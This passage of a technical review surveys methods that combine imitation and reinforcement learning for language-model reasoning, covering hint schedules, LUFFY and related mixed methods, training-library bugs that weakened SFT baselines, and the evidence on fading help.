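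| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Within the Qwen family, random hints more than doubled the smallest model's score compared with plain RL but lowered the largest model's, which looks a lot like expertise reversal in people. UFT beat random hints in four of the five models, but it differs from them in both its schedule and its SFT term. When Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar tested the cosine schedule without the SFT term, it beat random hints but did worse than SFT followed by RL. Adding the term closed that gap for small models, so part of the benefit came from learning to write the hint, not just from starting further along in the solution.

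The handover column calls for some caution because reinforcement started from a model that imitation had made slightly worse. Five passes of SFT over human-written solutions lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 17.1 to 15.3, which makes the handover a weak comparison.

### Putting the expert in the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, the best-known mixed method, which modifies GRPO. For each question, the model writes seven attempts instead of eight, and a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, completes the group. LUFFY scores all eight together and leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

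If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125. The expert's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so the update is mostly imitation. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 0.875, and the expert's solution gets only +0.125, the same as each of the model's own successes. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. LUFFY therefore has a kind of built-in fading that works separately for each question and needs no schedule.

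Simply adding the expert's solution worked well at first and then stalled at about the level of ordinary RL. The update weighted each of the expert's tokens by the probability the model already gave it, so the model mostly reinforced the parts it would have written anyway. Yan and colleagues replaced that weight with one that favours less likely tokens:

```
weight = 0.1 × π / (π + 0.1)²
```

The table compares the weights on one expert token, before multiplying by the advantage.

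| Model's probability for the expert's token | SFT | Mixing without the correction | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

LUFFY pulls hardest towards tokens that the model considers possible but unlikely. Its pull is always much weaker than SFT's.

On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1% with LUFFY, 48.2% with a handover from SFT to RL, and 45.5% with RL alone. On three tests of science and general knowledge, LUFFY's lead over the handover was wider, at 57.8% to 44.8%. LUFFY also used about 40% less computing time than the handover. When Yan and colleagues trained a Llama model on hard questions, the reward collapsed to zero under ordinary RL but kept rising with LUFFY. Several other groups then trained models on the same data with their own mixed methods and reported similar advantages over the handover.

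### The bugs in the baseline

Those advantages depended on software errors. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues traced the weak SFT results to two bugs in widely used training programs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into memory. When a batch of examples is too large to process at once, the software splits it into smaller parts and adds up their gradients before updating the model. With one memory-saving option switched on, only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser, so a model trained on batches of eight parts learned from only one part of each batch. Nothing crashed, and the loss still went down. The bug had been there since September 2024.

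The other bug affected how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. The framework averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each token in the first counted nine times as much as each token in the second.

The mixed methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug lowered only the SFT models' scores. On six tests, fixing the averaging alone raised the SFT score from 48.3 to 49.1, fixing DeepSpeed alone raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. SFT in a separate program without either bug scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

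Besides the bugs, SRFT, the strongest mixed method, had been compared with a weak baseline, an SFT model trained at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Using the usual settings raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points.

The table shows the corrected comparison, in per cent. The Llama-3.1-8B average covers five of the six mathematics tests.

| Method | How it combines imitation and RL | Qwen, mathematics | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects |
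|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | No RL | 52.2 | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| SFT then RL | Handover | 57.0 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | Adds both losses in every batch | 53.2 | 16.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | Imitates only when every attempt fails | 52.7 | 21.5 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | Model finishes solutions an expert began | 51.8 | 17.0 | 58.4 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | Alternates between SFT and RL | 48.8 | 15.6 | 56.2 |
| LUFFY (rerun) | Expert solution in each group | 46.3 | 14.4 | 58.0 |

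SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and by 22.2 on Llama. On Llama, even SFT alone beat every mixed method by more than 12 points. Llama's pretraining included less mathematics, so with mixed training it had to learn the basics while most of its own attempts failed. Its training reward never passed 30% with LUFFY or ReLIFT, but started at about 60% when RL followed SFT.

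The handover's advantage over the mixed methods did not come from using more computation. Limozin and colleagues also ran a short version with only 50 RL steps at a higher learning rate. It used roughly half of LUFFY's computation and still scored higher than every mixed method, averaging 55.6% on the Qwen mathematics tests.

SRFT kept its lead on the other subjects, 62.5 against 59.9, mostly because of a test of graduate-level science. This is the only result where a mixed method still looks better, and it relies on SRFT's published scores, because Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Both reruns scored below the published results in mathematics (LUFFY's published score was 50.1), so some of the gap on Qwen may reflect imperfect reproduction. The gap on Llama is too large to explain that way, although three of the Llama scores come from papers that used a simpler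 prompt format.

These results don't show that imitation and reinforcement have to be kept apart, because the handover also involved much more imitation. SFT gives every expert token a weight of 1, while LUFFY's weight never exceeds 0.25, and the SFT phase used a learning rate 50 times higher than the standard RL phase. Perhaps the mixed models hadn't imitated enough. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixed training might help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of these groups had tried. Bansal and colleagues got their best pass@32 by averaging SFT and RL updates equally, which is another reason not to rule out mixing.

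The test mostly didn't cover hint methods. Prefix-RFT is close to a hint method, but UFT appears only in a list of methods whose baselines may need checking. The bugs also matter less for most research on hints, because it usually compares RL with hints to RL without them, and neither uses SFT.

### Helping only with the questions a model fails

UFT gives hints on a schedule, whether or not a question needs one. Most of the newer methods give hints only after the model fails. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) first let the model attempt each question without a hint. Their general rule is to give a hint when all attempts get the same score, since GRPO needs differences in score to produce a learning signal. In practice they give one only when all attempts fail, because a hint doesn't help on a question the model always gets right.

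The model writes its own hint by turning a reference solution into a plan without the calculations. It then makes a new set of attempts with the plan in the prompt. If those all fail too, it writes a more detailed plan, up to three levels. When the question comes up again, the model starts without a hint, so the hints stop as soon as one unaided attempt succeeds.

RL with hints beat GRPO by 2.0 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.2 and 1.3 points on two Qwen models, averaged over six tests given without hints. The effect was clearer on 4,500 questions that the model had never solved during earlier training. RL with hints improved the model steadily on these questions, while ordinary RL made it worse over time. This was apparently because ordinary RL overfitted the model to the few questions it could solve. Plans written by the current model worked better than plans from its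 original version or from a stronger model.

Liao and colleagues also tried a rule that needs less computation. It raises the level of help when a question's success rate is low and never lowers it again. This rule did worse than the version that starts with no hint each time. The result suggests that withdrawing help may matter, but the better version also made extra attempts to find the right level.

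*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that hints worked better when they began after ordinary GRPO had levelled off than when they were present from the start, which simple fading would not predict. *Scaf-GRPO* also did worse with early hints. Both results are closer to productive failure, where students struggle first and get help later, than to an instructor who starts with a lot of help and takes it away. This is probably because a model improves quickly on its own at first, so early hints go to questions it was about to solve anyway.

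The kind of hint matters as well. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, abstract hints worked best and partial solutions slightly less well. When the hint contained the answer, the model learned to copy it, earning full reward but learning nothing that helped on the test. *Scaf-GRPO* likewise found that going straight to the most concrete hint lowered performance by 4.9% compared with starting from a general one.

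### How much does a correct attempt depend on the hint?

Copying the answer is an extreme form of overreliance on hints, which is usually harder to detect. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, by Xia, Xu and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether this overreliance does harm, because it compares two sets of hints that differ mainly in how much the model relies on them.

A second model, the hinter, writes the hints. When all eight attempts at a question fail, the hinter sees the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and suggests four hints. The learner makes eight attempts with each, and the training program keeps the best hint and its attempts for the update. To judge the hints, Xia and colleagues define the hint reliance of a correct attempt y:

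```
ρ = log π(y | question and hint) − log π(y | question)
```

If the model would have been just as likely to write y without the hint, ρ is zero. If the hint made y about 7.4 times as likely, ρ is 2. Averaging ρ over the correct attempts gives a lower limit on the model's success rate without the hint, p, in terms of its success rate with the hint, p_h:

```
p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)
```

Suppose the model succeeds half the time with a hint. If ρ is 2, it must succeed at least 7% of the time without the hint, since 0.5 × 0.135 ≈ 0.07. If ρ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 45% of the time without it. This is because a hint can raise the success rate only by making correct attempts more likely, so a large rise requires a large ρ.

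The bound describes the model before it has learned anything from the attempt. It also means that reliance can't be very low when a hint helps with a hard question. If the model's unaided success rate is 5% and a hint raises it to 50%, ρ has to be at least 2.3. A model that succeeds 45% of the time alone would hardly ever be given a hint, because it would fail all eight attempts in less than one in a hundred groups. Since help on hard questions requires some reliance, the hinter can at best avoid adding more than necessary.

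In practice, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the number of tokens, because longer attempts would otherwise look more reliant on the hint. The bound doesn't apply to this per-token value. For example, a ρ of 2 over 1,000 tokens becomes 0.002, and using that in the formula would give an unaided success rate of nearly 50% instead of 7%. The per-token value can still rank hints, which is enough for training. The hinter's reward is the chance that a hint produces a mixed group, multiplied by a penalty that grows with per-token reliance.

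The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, without hints, in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| *Scaf-GRPO* | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Liao and colleagues' self-written hints | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| Learned hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned hints, penalty for reliance | 24.6 | 44.2 |

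Penalising reliance added 0.9 points on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen. The gains carried over to tests of science and general knowledge, where accuracy rose by 0.8 and 1.8 points. The learner's reliance stayed low during training with the penalty but climbed steadily without it.

The penalty also made the hints shorter and less directly useful. On a geometry question about a moving line segment, the hinter trained without the penalty wrote 108 words that set up the equations, and the learner succeeded 38% of the time. The one trained with it wrote 18 words suggesting a general approach, and the learner succeeded 13% of the time. The less helpful style of hint led to the better model, so practice scores were again a poor guide to learning.

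Still, the gains are modest, and Xia and colleagues reported each run at its best checkpoint, which inflates the results for all the methods. The penalty also doesn't always work as intended. In another example, the supposedly conceptual hint for finding a trapezium's shorter diagonal gives the expected result as "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint is slightly wrong and nearly gives the answer away. Each training step also took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, so the methods were not compared at equal compute.

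This is reasonable evidence that relying on hints is harmful, but it does not show that the hints themselves are harmful. Even the learner with no penalty for relying on hints did better than the one trained without them.

### Has anyone isolated fading?

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares constant and shrinking help most directly. As in the other recent methods, the model attempts each question alone and gets hints only if every attempt fails. It writes four hints from the reference solution and makes eight attempts with each. The update includes both hinted and unhinted attempts, with a weight that sets how much the hinted ones count. Wang, Li and colleagues tried different schedules for this weight on Qwen3-8B and measured average accuracy on nine mathematics tests without hints.

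| Weight on hinted attempts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 47.6 |
| Constant | 45.0 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.3 |
| Falls exponentially, in stages | 51.3 |
| Falls as the model solves more questions alone | 53.8 |

Constant weighting left the model 2.6 points worse than training without hints. This is the best support so far for the prediction that a model trained with help it won't have on the test comes to rely on it. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because questions the model fails alone give no signal without hints but plenty with them, so the hinted attempts come to dominate the updates. They also found that the two kinds of attempt often pulled the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, so getting better with hints did little for performance without them. With several hints per question and no reduction in weight, accuracy rose faster at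 first and then fell, while with a single hint it rose more slowly but kept rising.

Every shrinking schedule beat the constant one, but shrinking the weight also reduces the total influence of the hints. If the constant weight was 1 and the straight line ran from 1 to 0, the model trained with the straight line got half as much hinted training overall. A constant weight of 0.5 might have done just as well. The shrinking schedules' results also differed from one another by as much as the straight line's differed from the constant weight's, so the effect of fading depends on the schedule. These schedules reduced how much the model learned from hinted attempts but did not shorten the hints.

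Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did withdraw the hints in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*. A stronger model splits each solution into steps and rates how crucial each one is. The learner first gets the most crucial steps of a hard question as hints, then loses the least important remaining one each time it has practised the question a set number of times. The model trained this way averaged 62.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 60.8% for a model that kept its hints. Here too, the model with permanent hints got more help in total, and it never practised those questions without hints, as it would have to on the tests.

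Unaided practice may matter more than gradualness. A model gets a period of it whether its hints fade or stop all at once, so comparing either approach with permanent hints shows only that some unaided practice is useful. Testing whether gradual fading helps requires comparing it with a sudden stop, and there is little evidence on that. On their smallest model, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar compared UFT with a version that shortened the hints in a few large steps. Both stopped giving hints at step 300. UFT learned faster and more steadily, though its extra SFT term may have contributed. However, SFT followed by RL stops imitation about as suddenly as possible, and it beat every mixed method that Limozin and colleagues examined.

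Fading out help does not guarantee that its benefit will last. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports an experiment in which some physics problems came with a description of how to set them up. The chance of getting a description fell linearly to zero over 60 steps. In correct attempts with a description, the model established 62 of 68 disputed points in the reasoning, but in later attempts without one it established only 12 of 57. On new problems, it scored 0.09 points higher than a model that had never had the descriptions, with an interval from −1.38 to 1.75.

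Hints may also speed up learning without broadening it. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared models trained by RL with and without hints, once each had learned its training problems equally well. Models with hints reached that point in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. They did about as well on closely related problems and no better on more distant ones. Renkl and colleagues found a similar limit when students learned from faded worked examples.

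The best-supported finding is that help should be adjusted to the learner's progress rather than follow a fixed schedule. In *Teach to Learn*, the weight that responded to the model's progress worked better than both fixed schedules. *ADHint* (2025) sets the length of each hint by the difficulty of the question, and it did worse when a preset declining schedule set the length instead. Salden and colleagues found some evidence of the same effect in students using an adaptive computer tutor. GRPO adds a mechanical reason, since groups with both right and wrong answers are most common when the success rate is near one half, and the amount of help needed to reach that rate varies between questions and over time.

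The prediction that fading beats both constant help and abrupt removal has been only partly tested. Fading usually beats constant help, but in those experiments it also meant less help overall. No one has compared all three with the same total help and the same computation. Adding just two runs to Wang, Li and colleagues' set-up would allow this comparison, one with the hinted attempts at half weight throughout and one with them at full weight for the first half and zero after that.
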